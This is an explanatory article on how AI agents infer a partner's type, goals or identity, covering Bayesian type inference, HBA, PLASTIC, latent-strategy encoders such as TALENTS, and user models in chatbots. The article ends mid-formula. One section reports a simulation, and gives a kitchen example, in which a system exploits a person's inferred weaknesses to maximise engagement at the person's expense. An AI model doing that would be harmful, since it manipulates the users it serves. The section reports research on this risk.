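# How AI systems infer a partner's strategy or a user's identity, and how those inferences can be audited

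## What it means to model another agent

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that infer hidden facts about whoever they deal with, such as what a teammate is about to do, how an opponent tends to play, or what a chatbot user wants. People do this too. When a cook works a first shift with a new colleague and neither has time to talk, the cook has to work out whether the colleague would rather chop or serve only from what the colleague does. The kitchen runs badly if both do the same job.

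A cook and a colleague sharing a kitchen can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The colleague is the cook's *partner*, the term for any agent, human or artificial, that another agent interacts with. An *opponent* is a partner with conflicting goals. The colleague's *policy* is the rule that leads from a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action, even if the colleague has never put it into words. The *interaction history* is the record of what each side has observed and done so far, such as who picked up the knife and who walked out to the tables. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some part of this history and returns a prediction about the other agent.

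Suppose the cook assumes that every colleague is either a chopper or a server. Each kind is a *type*, one of a set of possible ways a partner may behave. The cook infers a colleague's type from the history, for instance by Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in. Another approach uses no list of types. A program learns from recordings of many shifts to compress a partner's current way of working into a short vector, perhaps eight numbers long, called a *latent strategy*. No single number has to correspond to a trait we can name, but partners who work alike should get similar vectors. The cooking-game agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines the two approaches by sorting such vectors into clusters and treating each cluster as a type.

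The *best response* is the behaviour that produces the best outcome against a given partner strategy. Suppose a cook and a colleague make ten dishes an hour when one chops and the other serves, four when both chop and two when both serve. Serving is the best response to a chopper, and chopping is the best response to a server. If the cook gives probability $q$ to the colleague being a chopper, serving yields $10q + 2(1-q)$ dishes an hour on average and chopping yields $4q + 10(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q = 4/7$, or about 57%. The value of an inference about a partner depends on the decisions it can change, so going from 60% to 95% sure that the colleague is a chopper doesn't affect what the cook should do, while going from 50% to 60% means the cook should switch from chopping to serving.

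### Behaviour, goals and identity

Calling a partner a "chopper" is a claim only about the partner's behaviour. Two strangers can share a type, and the same colleague can be a chopper on Monday and a server on Friday. What a partner will do, what the partner wants and who the partner is are separate questions, and a system can answer any one correctly while getting the others wrong.

A cook can predict a colleague's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the reason for it. The colleague chops all evening, every evening, and the cook concludes that the colleague likes chopping, when in fact the manager ordered it. The cook's prediction fails when the manager goes on holiday, because the colleague is no longer being told to chop.

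More observation doesn't necessarily fix this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function $R$, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into conduct with the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The paper shows that even if the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, every reward function is compatible with it, given a suitable planner. For example, a colleague who chops might love chopping and act sensibly, or hate chopping and always pick the option they like least.

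That last colleague is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out, because flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward gives a description about as short as the original. To exclude the absurd reading, the observer has to supply an assumption about how people work. Humans make many such assumptions without noticing, so the result is less of an obstacle for a cook than for a program that starts with none. The cook can also ask, but the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and believing it takes a further assumption about honesty and self-knowledge.

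An agent that misjudges its partner's goal can fail even when it sees every move the partner makes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a two-player cooking game used to test cooperation. One kitchen has orders for onion soup and tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. The researchers used a standard method, training a pool of artificial partners to maximise the game's score and then training an agent to work with all of them. Every partner in the pool settled on onion soup. When the trained agent met a partner who fetched tomatoes, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. The agent had never trained with a partner whose private reward differed from the game's. To fix this, Yu and colleagues give the partners in the pool hidden reward functions of their own.

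An agent can also make the reverse error, knowing a partner's goal but misjudging its next move. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) places agents in kitchens where they all share one reward, for delivering a finished dish, so none of them has to infer what the others ultimately want. They still get in each other's way. Once the tomato and lettuce are chopped, a partner might combine them and then plate them, plate the lettuce first, or plate the tomato first. A partner crossing the room could be on the way to any of these sub-tasks because, as Wang and colleagues note, several intentions can produce the same action.

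Identity covers the fairly stable facts about a partner, such as age, profession or state of health, and whether this is the same individual as last time. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the right dose of a painkiller for a six-year-old, and the system infers that the user is a worried parent. It has identified the goal correctly but not the person, and its reply may explain things the nurse learned years ago. Asserting something about a user that the evidence does not support is *over-inference*, and here the evidence supported little more than "wants a dose for a child". A system can also identify the person correctly but not the goal, as when the cook recognises the new colleague as the pastry chef from the hotel down the road and leaves the desserts to them, unaware that they quit the hotel to stop making desserts.

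Doing well in an interaction is weak evidence that a system has inferred any of these things. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), a study of language models playing hide-and-seek, points out that a player can exploit an opponent's habits without tracking what the opponent believes. Researchers therefore look for ways to examine a system's predictions directly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes one method for agents that have learned to forecast the next state of the game. Researchers can check where the forecast places the partner and work out which action the agent expected. This tests only the prediction of behaviour, so an agent could pass with no representation of what the partner wants.

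### Three lines of research

Opponent modelling is the oldest of the research traditions behind this work. In "fictitious play", which George Brown described in 1951, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and treats those proportions as the other's strategy. If the other player has chosen rock in six of ten rounds, the forecast for the next round is a 60% chance of rock. Computer chess programs long used minimax instead, planning against a faultless opponent. Researchers came to realize that real players have limits, and that a program with information about those limits could do better than minimax. According to Albrecht and Stone, the name "opponent modelling" stuck because so much early work concerned competitive games, and many researchers now use it for any kind of partner.

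Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates one has never met, without agreeing on conventions beforehand. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Their opening example is a cyclist who falls in a park abroad. Several strangers run over to help, but they don't all share a language, and nobody can tell who has a phone or knows first aid. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed removing a random member from a competent team and seeing which candidate fills the gap better, over many teams and tasks. If a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent should learn it and then play the best response, but the problem is much harder if the teammate is adapting too. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues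 add that the agent can't control its teammates' policies and can affect what they do only through the ways they already respond to others.

The third tradition is reinforcement learning with latent intentions. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a numerical reward, and the program uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much of it as possible over time. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a partner who changes between meetings. Its running example is a self-driving car that meets the same human driver every day and should slow down the traffic behind it before roadworks. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver slows down that day but overtakes the next. The driver's latent strategy $z$ (follow the car, or avoid it) stays constant within a meeting, then changes according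 to a rule, the *latent dynamics*, that depends on the old strategy and on what happened in the meeting. Although the designers wrote no separate reward for influence, maximising reward over many meetings gives the car a reason to earn the driver's trust first, because a driver who follows is easier to slow down.

### Language models and the places a user model can sit

Predicting users is also an old branch of the subject. Albrecht and Stone cite a program from 1998 that learned to guess a computer user's next command from the previous one. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came to predict users through predicting text. They compute a probability for each possible next fragment of the text they are given. What people write depends on who they are and what they want, so facts about the writer can help a network predict the text well.

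The network turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. At a given layer and point in the text, they form a long vector, $h$. A researcher who suspects that $h$ encodes the user's age can collect activations from conversations with users of known age and train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "teenager" if the result is positive. If the probe predicts well on new conversations, then $h$ contains information about age, but the network may not use it. The researcher can test whether it does by *steering*, which means replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with teenagers and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checking whether the replies change.

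A model computes activations for one particular text, so a company has to store anything it wants to carry from one conversation to the next, and several products now do this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on the user's past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a new version that uses a background process called "dreaming" to synthesise a memory state from many conversations, so users no longer have to ask it to remember something. The Decoder describes a summary page that sorts the result under headings such as work, hobbies, travel and education, and lets users correct it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined a collection of real ChatGPT memories and found that 28% contained personal data as defined by European data protection law and 52% contained psychological information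 about the user.

A *user model* is information that a system holds about a particular user and that can change how the system treats that user. It may sit in a network's activations, in a written profile, or in a learned embedding, a vector that the system keeps for each user, as a video service might do for its viewers. A latent strategy is the same kind of object as a learned embedding. OpenAI's help page gives the example of dietary preferences that ChatGPT works into a restaurant search. A stored note of those preferences is part of a user model if the system uses it this way, but not if it sits in a file that no process ever reads. An age that a probe can decode from activations is not part of a user model either if it has no effect on anything the system does. Showing that a system has a user model therefore requires finding the information, changing it, and checking whether the system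 treats the user differently.

### Serving a person and influencing a person

*Tailored influence* is the use of what one has inferred about someone to change that person's beliefs or actions. The inference that lets a system help a particular person also makes tailored influence possible. For example, a cook who has correctly inferred that a colleague dreads serving can quietly take over the tables, but can also threaten to hand them back unless the colleague works on Saturday.

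*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a small simulation of the problem, in which a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five relate to the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is $e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$, where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the first five features and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the other five and the user's irrationalities. The user benefits only if the video closely matches their preferences, and doing something else instead has a value of zero.

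A recommender that had full information about both and chose the video the user was most likely to finish succeeded about 77% of the time and left the user at around −2.4 per video. A recommender that chose the video the user would most prefer succeeded about 46% of the time and left the user at around +3. Both knew the user's preferences in full but maximised different things. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions, above all that cliffhangers are worth nothing to anybody, so it is not an estimate of what real platforms do.

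The recommender's starting information also affected how much harm it did. Among the recommenders that maximised finished videos, the one that began with only the user's preferences did the least harm, but the harm grew as it learned the user's weaknesses too. It learned them from its ordinary daily record of whether the user had watched the video to the end, which carries information about both preferences and weaknesses.

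## Inferring which known type a partner is

The simplest way to use types is to fix a list of them in advance and infer from the partner's actions which one fits. John Harsanyi brought types into game theory in 1967, for games where players have private information. In AI, a type is usually a program that takes the interaction history and returns a probability for each action the partner could take next. It can be as simple as "always chop" or as complicated as a program that learns about the agent.

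The agent starts by giving each type a prior probability, its estimate before it has seen the partner do anything. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type had assigned to that action, then divides the results by their total so that they sum to 1 again. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, weighting each type's predictions by the type's current probability. After $t$ rounds, the probability of type $\theta$ is

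$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(a^\tau \mid H^\tau,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(a^\tau \mid H^\tau,\theta')}$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the prior, $a^\tau$ is what the partner did in round $\tau$, and $\pi(a^\tau \mid H^\tau,\theta)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ would do that after the history $H^\tau$.

### A worked example

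In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent plays this game repeatedly with a partner who either plays tit-for-tat, repeating the agent's previous move, or always defects. Each type does the opposite of its rule 10% of the time, and the agent starts by assigning each type a 50% probability.

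If an agent starts by considering tit-for-tat and always-defect equally likely, each has a probability of 0.5. After the agent cooperates, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the next round with probability 0.9, and an always-defect partner does so with probability 0.1. If the partner cooperates, multiplying these by 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the probability of tit-for-tat rises to 90%. A second such round changes the ratio to 0.81 to 0.01 and raises the probability to about 98.8%. If the partner had defected in that second round instead, the probability would have returned to 50%.

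Now suppose the agent defected last round. Both types of partner then defect with a probability of 0.9, so whatever the partner does, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the same number and learns nothing. Each type's probability would still be 50% after a thousand rounds like this.

The agent therefore has to cooperate to find out which type its partner is, but defecting earns more in any single round. An agent that plans only one round ahead will keep defecting and never find out. Planning two rounds ahead is enough to change this. Say the agent has just defected, so either type will probably defect now. Defecting in both of the next two rounds earns an average of 1.4 points per round, or 2.8 in total. Cooperating now earns an average of only 0.3, but it raises the chance that the partner cooperates next round from 10% to 50%. Defecting in that round then earns an average of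 3.0, for a total of 3.3.

That gain comes from tit-for-tat reciprocating cooperation, and the agent gets the information without giving up any points. In a longer game, the information is itself worth points. Always cooperating earns 2.7 points a round from tit-for-tat and 0.3 from always-defect, while always defecting earns 1.4 from either. An agent that must commit to one of these two plans without knowing the partner's type averages at most 1.5 points a round, while an agent that knows the type averages 2.05.

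### Planning with types: HBA

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a general algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The second name refers to Richard Bellman, whose equation values an action by its immediate payoff plus the best that can follow. With one partner and no changing environment, HBA values its own action $a$ at

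$$E(a) = \sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta \mid H)\sum_{b}\pi(b \mid H,\theta)\left[u(a,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} E'(a')\right]$$

where $b$ runs over the partner's possible actions, $u$ is the payoff, $\gamma$ sets how much later payoffs count, and $E'$ is the same calculation one round later, with $a$ and $b$ added to the history.

The original version kept the agent's beliefs fixed while the agent looked ahead. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version that recomputes those beliefs at every imagined step, so the value of an action includes the value of what it might reveal. Such an agent needs no separate rule for experimenting, provided that the true type is on its list and it can look far enough ahead. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical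 versions stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the futures.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA in a foraging game in which players collect food from a grid. Each player and food item has a level, and players can lift an item only if their combined level is at least the item's, so they often have to go to the same one. HBA's list contained four simple rules, such as "go to the nearest food", all of which assumed that the partner could see the whole grid. None of its partners fitted the list exactly, because they could see only part of the grid. Some were also learning algorithms, and some switched type during the game. HBA still earned more than twice as much per time step as three learning algorithms that had no list of types, and more than three times as much when it gave recent actions extra weight. It finished about 83% of its games, compared with 73% to 75% for those three algorithms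 and 100% for six human players.

The same researchers also tested HBA at a public science exhibition in London in 2012, where 427 visitors played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a rival algorithm without knowing which was which. In the prisoner's dilemma, HBA had five types on its list, including tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator. In over 28% of the games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival. HBA's average payoff did not differ significantly from the rival's, so the visitors were the ones who benefited. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won 53.71% of the time and its rival 43.98%, but again the average payoffs did not differ significantly.

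### Learning the list from past teammates: PLASTIC

HBA's designers wrote its types by hand. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that builds its list of types from earlier teammates. PLASTIC-Model, one of two versions of the paper's PLASTIC algorithm, observes each kind of past teammate (for 50,000 steps in the experiments) and trains a decision tree to predict that teammate's next move from features such as the other players' positions. When the agent joins a new team, it keeps a probability for each tree and plans by simulating many possible futures.

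PLASTIC-Policy is for games such as simulated robot soccer, where planning this way is too slow or too inaccurate. It learns a complete policy for playing with each past team, then follows the policy for the past team most like the new one. To judge this, it searches its records of each past team for the moment most like the present one, then compares what happened next in that record with what happens next in the current game.

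Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in a pursuit game where four predators must surround a prey. On a 20-by-20 grid, a team that included the PLASTIC agent caught the prey 15.07 times in 500 steps, against 6.12 times when the agent behaved like its teammates. With another kind of teammate, the figures were 14.47 and 2.60. These results show the value of planning a best response but provide little evidence about inference, because the agent had the correct model of its teammates from the start. The harder tests used more than 40 unfamiliar teams in pursuit and 7 in soccer, which independent developers had written without trying to make them alike. PLASTIC still found enough similarity between old and new teams to adapt quickly.

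A learned model will sometimes be wrong about a partner it mostly fits. Under the standard formula, if a type gives an action zero probability and the partner takes that action once, the type's probability drops to zero and can never recover. PLASTIC instead multiplies each type's probability by $1 - \eta(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the type gave to the observed action and $\eta$ is at most 0.5. A completely wrong prediction then reduces a type's weight by at most half.

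This makes learning slower. In the prisoner's dilemma example with $\eta = 0.5$, one cooperative reply raises the probability of tit-for-tat from 50% to 63%, compared with 90% under the standard formula. The agent needs about eight such replies to reach 98.8%, which the standard formula reaches in two. Barrett and colleagues also write that the rule will converge on the true model if that model is in the set, but this can fail when partners randomise. For example, suppose a partner plays A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the agent considers only the true type and "always A". With $\eta = 0.5$, the true type's weight shrinks by about 22% a round on average and that of "always A" by about 19%, so the agent becomes sure that the partner is "always A". The standard formula would eliminate that type the first time the partner played B.

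### What convergence guarantees

Albrecht and colleagues extended a 1993 result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer to prove that the standard formula leads to accurate predictions under certain conditions. Suppose the partner keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list has a nonzero prior. Then for any margin $\epsilon > 0$, after some time the agent's probability for every possible future stays within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ of the true probability.

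The theorem is about predictions, and an agent can predict perfectly without ever learning its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner who cooperates as long as the agent does. Once the agent defects, the partner may switch to defecting forever, with a probability of 10% for one type and 50% for the other. If the partner switches at the first defection, the agent's belief in the second type rises from 50% to 83% and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on. This does no harm within the game, but it would matter if someone read the 83% as a finding about the partner, or if the agent carried it into a game where the two types behave differently.

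The predictions also cover only the future that the agent's own behaviour brings about. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat partner satisfies the theorem because it correctly expects defection, but it never discovers that it could have earned almost twice as much.

The standard formula can break down if the partner changes type. Suppose a partner flips a coin each round to decide between being an "always A" player and an "always B" player. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has a probability of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. One remedy is to add up the probabilities that a type gave to the partner's actions instead of multiplying them. This gives the right answer for the coin-flipper, half and half, but the wrong answer in some easier cases. If a partner always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "A or B at random", then after 100 rounds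 the totals are 100 and 50. The agent gives the true type a probability of two thirds, and more rounds won't change that. Albrecht and colleagues proved that adding finds the right proportions if, in the long run, the types stop randomising and never choose the same action as each other. Tit-for-tat and always-defect, with their 10% errors, meet neither condition.

When an agent has several partners, their types may also be linked. If two teammates are each equally likely to be either of two types, but are never the same type on the same day, an agent that tracks them separately will give 25% probability to each of the four combinations, two of which never happen. Tracking the combinations jointly solves this, but their number grows exponentially with the number of partners.

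Even without zeros, multiplying makes an agent slow to notice a change. If a partner returns cooperation for twenty rounds and then stops, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma example needs another twenty rounds to get back to 50%. To fix this, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added instead of multiplying and gave recent rounds more weight. In a foraging test where the partner's type changed every 10 to 20 steps, this version of HBA did as well as one that always knew the current type. Another fix, the fixed-share update, returns a little probability to every type each round.

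People do seem to change type often. HBA estimated that visitors at the exhibition went through an average of 4.45 types in 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and 8.25 in rock-paper-scissors. However, a visitor who stuck to one strategy that wasn't on HBA's list could look like someone switching between listed strategies.

### Why priors matter even when learning is fast

Albrecht and colleagues tested how the prior affects HBA in 78 two-player games, giving HBA ten types that always included the true one. HBA often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20, but the choice of prior could still make a significant difference to its long-run payoffs. This was because the prior determined HBA's opening moves, which shaped how the partner behaved from then on. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

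In some games, an agent's prior can also keep it from seeing evidence that would change that prior. The agent that plans two rounds ahead in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate after a defection only if it assigns tit-for-tat a probability above about 34%. If it starts at 30%, it defects, learns nothing, and ends the game still at 30%.

In these experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, HBA did consistently better with a prior that favoured types that would give it high payoffs than with an even prior, although the prior had no effect on the partner's actual type. They compare this to optimism in the face of uncertainty. HBA began by acting as though its partner was one of the favoured types. If it was, the plan worked, and if it wasn't, HBA soon detected the error. A prior that favoured types that would themselves get high payoffs raised the partner's payoffs instead.

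### When the true type is not on the list

All of these guarantees assume that the partner's true type is on the list. The formula divides by the total over the listed types, so the probabilities sum to 1 even if every type fits badly. A belief of 99% in one type means that it has predicted much better than the others on the list, but it may still have predicted badly.

Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma is really an unconditional cooperator. An agent that cooperates every round will soon be almost certain that the partner is playing tit-for-tat. Its predictions will be good as long as it keeps cooperating, and the mistake will show only if it defects and the partner doesn't retaliate.

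Whether a wrong list does damage depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who alternates left, right, left, right, and an agent that has to match the partner's action once. If the agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right", neither type describes the partner, but the agent still succeeds by the second round because both types correctly predict right in that round. If the list contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent expects to match the partner every time but always picks the opposite action, so it never completes the task. They call a list "critical" if it can trap an agent in a loop like this.

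They also worked out when an agent with wrong types will do as well as one that knows the truth. If the list isn't critical, and the agent only takes actions that a fully informed agent might also have taken, it has the same chance as the informed agent of eventually completing the task. A stricter condition, which requires the two agents to move between equivalent situations with equal probability, also gives them the same chance of finishing by any given deadline. The cook's 57% threshold is an everyday example, since an error does no harm if it leaves the estimate on the same side of the threshold. These results apply to finishing a task, not to earning the highest payoff, and checking the conditions requires knowing the partner's true type.

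An agent doesn't know its partner's true type during an interaction, so Albrecht and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether a single type is plausible on its own. The agent uses the type to generate imaginary sequences of actions, scores these and the partner's real actions for how well they fit the type, and rejects the type if the real score would be very unusual among the imaginary ones. With most scoring methods, the test was right nearly 100% of the time for partners that acted randomly and ignored the agent. For partners that adapted to the agent, it often failed to reject wrong types because the agent's own behaviour never exposed how they differed from the true one. The test did much better when the agent chose its actions at random, particularly with partners that were decision trees, because this exposed more of each tree. An agent may therefore have to act differently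 than it otherwise would to check its model of a partner.

### When individuals of one type differ

An agent can also identify a partner's type correctly and still respond badly, because it learned the wrong response to that type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a pet-boarding business whose owner, Alice, has two ways of looking after cats. The first satisfies 600 of 1,000 customers and the second 500 of 1,000, so Alice uses the first for all cats. Then she separates the kittens from the adults and finds that the second way is better for both.

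This is Simpson's paradox, and it can happen if Alice used the two methods on different mixtures of cats. The following made-up numbers fit the totals in the example:

| | Adult cats satisfied | Kittens satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| Second method | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 |

The first method looks better only because Alice mostly used it on adults, who are easier to please. Collecting more data the same way would make her more confident in the wrong answer.

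The same thing can happen to an agent that learns one best response per type, if its policy during training is related to which individuals it meets. Xing and colleagues call this type confounding. To correct for it, the agent should ask how well a policy $\pi$ would do if it used that policy on the type's normal mixture of individuals:

$$p(y^\star \mid do(\pi), \theta) = \sum_{n} p(y^\star \mid \pi, n)\, p(n \mid \theta)$$

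Here $y^\star$ is the best possible outcome, $n$ runs over the individuals of type $\theta$, and $do(\pi)$ means that the agent imposes the policy regardless of which individual it has met. In the table, 60% of all the cats are adults. If both methods were used on that mixture, the first would satisfy 50% of customers and the second 60%, which reverses Alice's conclusion. Xing and colleagues' algorithm, CTCAT, approximates this correction by reweighting the agent's training experience with each individual, and it was robust to confounding in both standard teamwork games and more realistic tasks. Their derivation assumes that the agent can tell the individuals apart during training, and that nothing else affects both the policy and the outcome. Alice, for example, could not have made the correction without recording the cats' ages.

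## Learning partner strategies from recorded play

The agents in the previous section needed a person to list the types, or at least to keep each past teammate's records separate. A neural network can also find strategies in unsorted recordings. In the usual design, an *encoder* compresses a stretch of a partner's play into a vector, called the *latent strategy*, and a *decoder* predicts the partner's next actions from that vector. No one defines the strategies for the network. If differences between partners help predict their next actions, training leads the encoder to include those differences in the vector, because the decoder has no other source for them.

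A network like this can reveal strategies that its designers didn't know about. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained one to watch artificial agents moving around small grid mazes and predict what they would do. Some of these agents could see only the nearby squares and had no memory. The network's vectors for them fell into two clusters. When the researchers compared the predictions for each cluster, they found that agents in one explored clockwise and agents in the other anticlockwise. Each agent had learned to follow either the right-hand wall or the left-hand wall, the two classic rules for exploring a maze without memory.

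Unlike that network, which only observed, the cooking-game agent TALENTS uses its vectors to choose actions alongside a partner it has never met (*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*).

### Collecting varied play

The recordings have to contain many ways of playing. Agents that train only with copies of themselves don't produce this variety, because each pair settles on conventions that other agents don't share. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a small example. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters, and Bob has to guess the number from the letter. Any of the 24 one-to-one codes works perfectly, so a Bob who has practised with one Alice will usually fail with another. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State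 Blocking*, trained teams of four agents to spread out over four destinations. The agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other training runs.

*Population-based training*, the approach behind the onion-soup agent, deals with this by training an agent with a varied pool of artificial partners. One method trains several partners from different random starting points and keeps unfinished versions of each to stand in for less skilled players. Another adds a reward for variety across the population. The TALENTS experiments used both, along with a third method that gives partners bonuses or penalties for particular behaviors. This method divides nine behaviors, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients, into three groups of three. It trains one partner for each combination of bonuses and penalties within a group, which makes 24 partners. For washing plates, the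 bonus is 20 and the penalty is 30. Each population supplied between 500 and 700 recorded games, none with human players.

A decoder can add new partners to such a population. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called GAMMA, in which a decoder turns random vectors into partners that blend the recorded ones. A single cooperator trains with them all. In a study with 80 people, in a kitchen that offered both onion and tomato soup, GAMMA scored 88 on average, compared with 64 for training directly on the best simulated population. The paper also reports that gaps in the recorded games can carry over to the cooperator. Another of the populations had never learned to use tomatoes, and a GAMMA agent built from its games didn't learn to use them either.

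### The training objective

The TALENTS encoder reads the last 50 steps of a partner's play, or about five seconds at the speed of its games with people. The vector has eight numbers, and for each of them the encoder outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The system draws a vector $z$ from that distribution and passes it to the decoder along with the current state of the kitchen, $o_t$. The decoder then gives probabilities for the partner's actions over the next 50 steps. This design is a *variational autoencoder*, and training adjusts both parts to maximise

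$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau_{t-h:t})}\big[\log p(a_{t:t+H} \mid z, o_t)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{t-h:t}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where $\tau_{t-h:t}$ is the recent play, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $a_{t:t+H}$ is what the partner actually did next, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number.

The first term is larger when the decoder gave a high probability to what the partner went on to do. Since the decoder receives the state of the kitchen as input, the vector doesn't have to record where the pots are. It is more useful for recording things that aren't in the kitchen state, such as a partner's habit of leaving dirty plates to someone else.

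The second term penalises the encoder for storing information in the vectors. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the vectors close together, so a vector drawn from between two recorded strategies should decode into sensible play. TALENTS relies on this later to generate practice partners.

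Suppose the encoder gives one of the eight numbers a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.5^2) \approx 2.3$. TALENTS raised $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 during training, so the final penalty is about 0.12. If this number lets the decoder raise the probability of one of the next 50 actions from 50% to 90%, the first term gains $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$, which is much more than the penalty. Encoding a habit that shows up once in a hundred games improves the predictions very little on average, so the encoder may leave it out even if the habit decides those games.

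Penalizing the network for the information it stores in the vectors can also make them easier for people to interpret. Rabinowitz and colleagues first trained their network on the maze agents without this penalty and could find no structure in each vector's eight numbers. With the penalty, four of the numbers carried no information, two indicated the kind of agent, and two indicated which object the agent preferred.

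TALENTS predicts a long stretch of future actions instead of only the next one, an idea from MeLIBA, the system in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* by Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021). MeLIBA splits the vector into a permanent part, for the partner's character, and a part that changes during the game. Zintgraf and colleagues tested it in the game of chicken, where each driver chooses whether to swerve, against opponents who swerved only after MeLIBA had done so once, twice or three times in a row. The permanent part came to identify the opponent, and the changing part counted the swerves. MeLIBA's policy also received the spread of each number in the vector, so it could act differently when its estimates were uncertain.

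### From vectors to types

TALENTS next sorts its vectors into clusters using K-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The designers chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The best number for the kitchen called Open was 11.

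The system then trains a cooperator to respond to each cluster. For every practice game, it picks a cluster, draws a vector from it and has the decoder play the partner. The cooperator is a single network with a separate set of numbers for each cluster, which make it more or less likely to choose each of 27 high-level actions, such as picking up a plate. For example, with a cluster of partners who never wash up, it can learn to wash more plates itself. The designers also tried feeding the cluster into the network as an ordinary input, but this made the cooperator's responses to different partners less distinct.

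### Tracking a partner during a game

In a real game, the system has to work out which cluster the partner belongs to. It could run the encoder on the partner's play and look up the nearest cluster, but an encoder that has only seen artificial players can give unreliable vectors for people. TALENTS instead has the decoder predict the partner's next action once for each cluster, then checks the predictions against what the partner does. If cluster $c$ has weight $w_c$ and gave the partner's action a probability of $p_c$, the new weight $w_c'$ is

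$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c' = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

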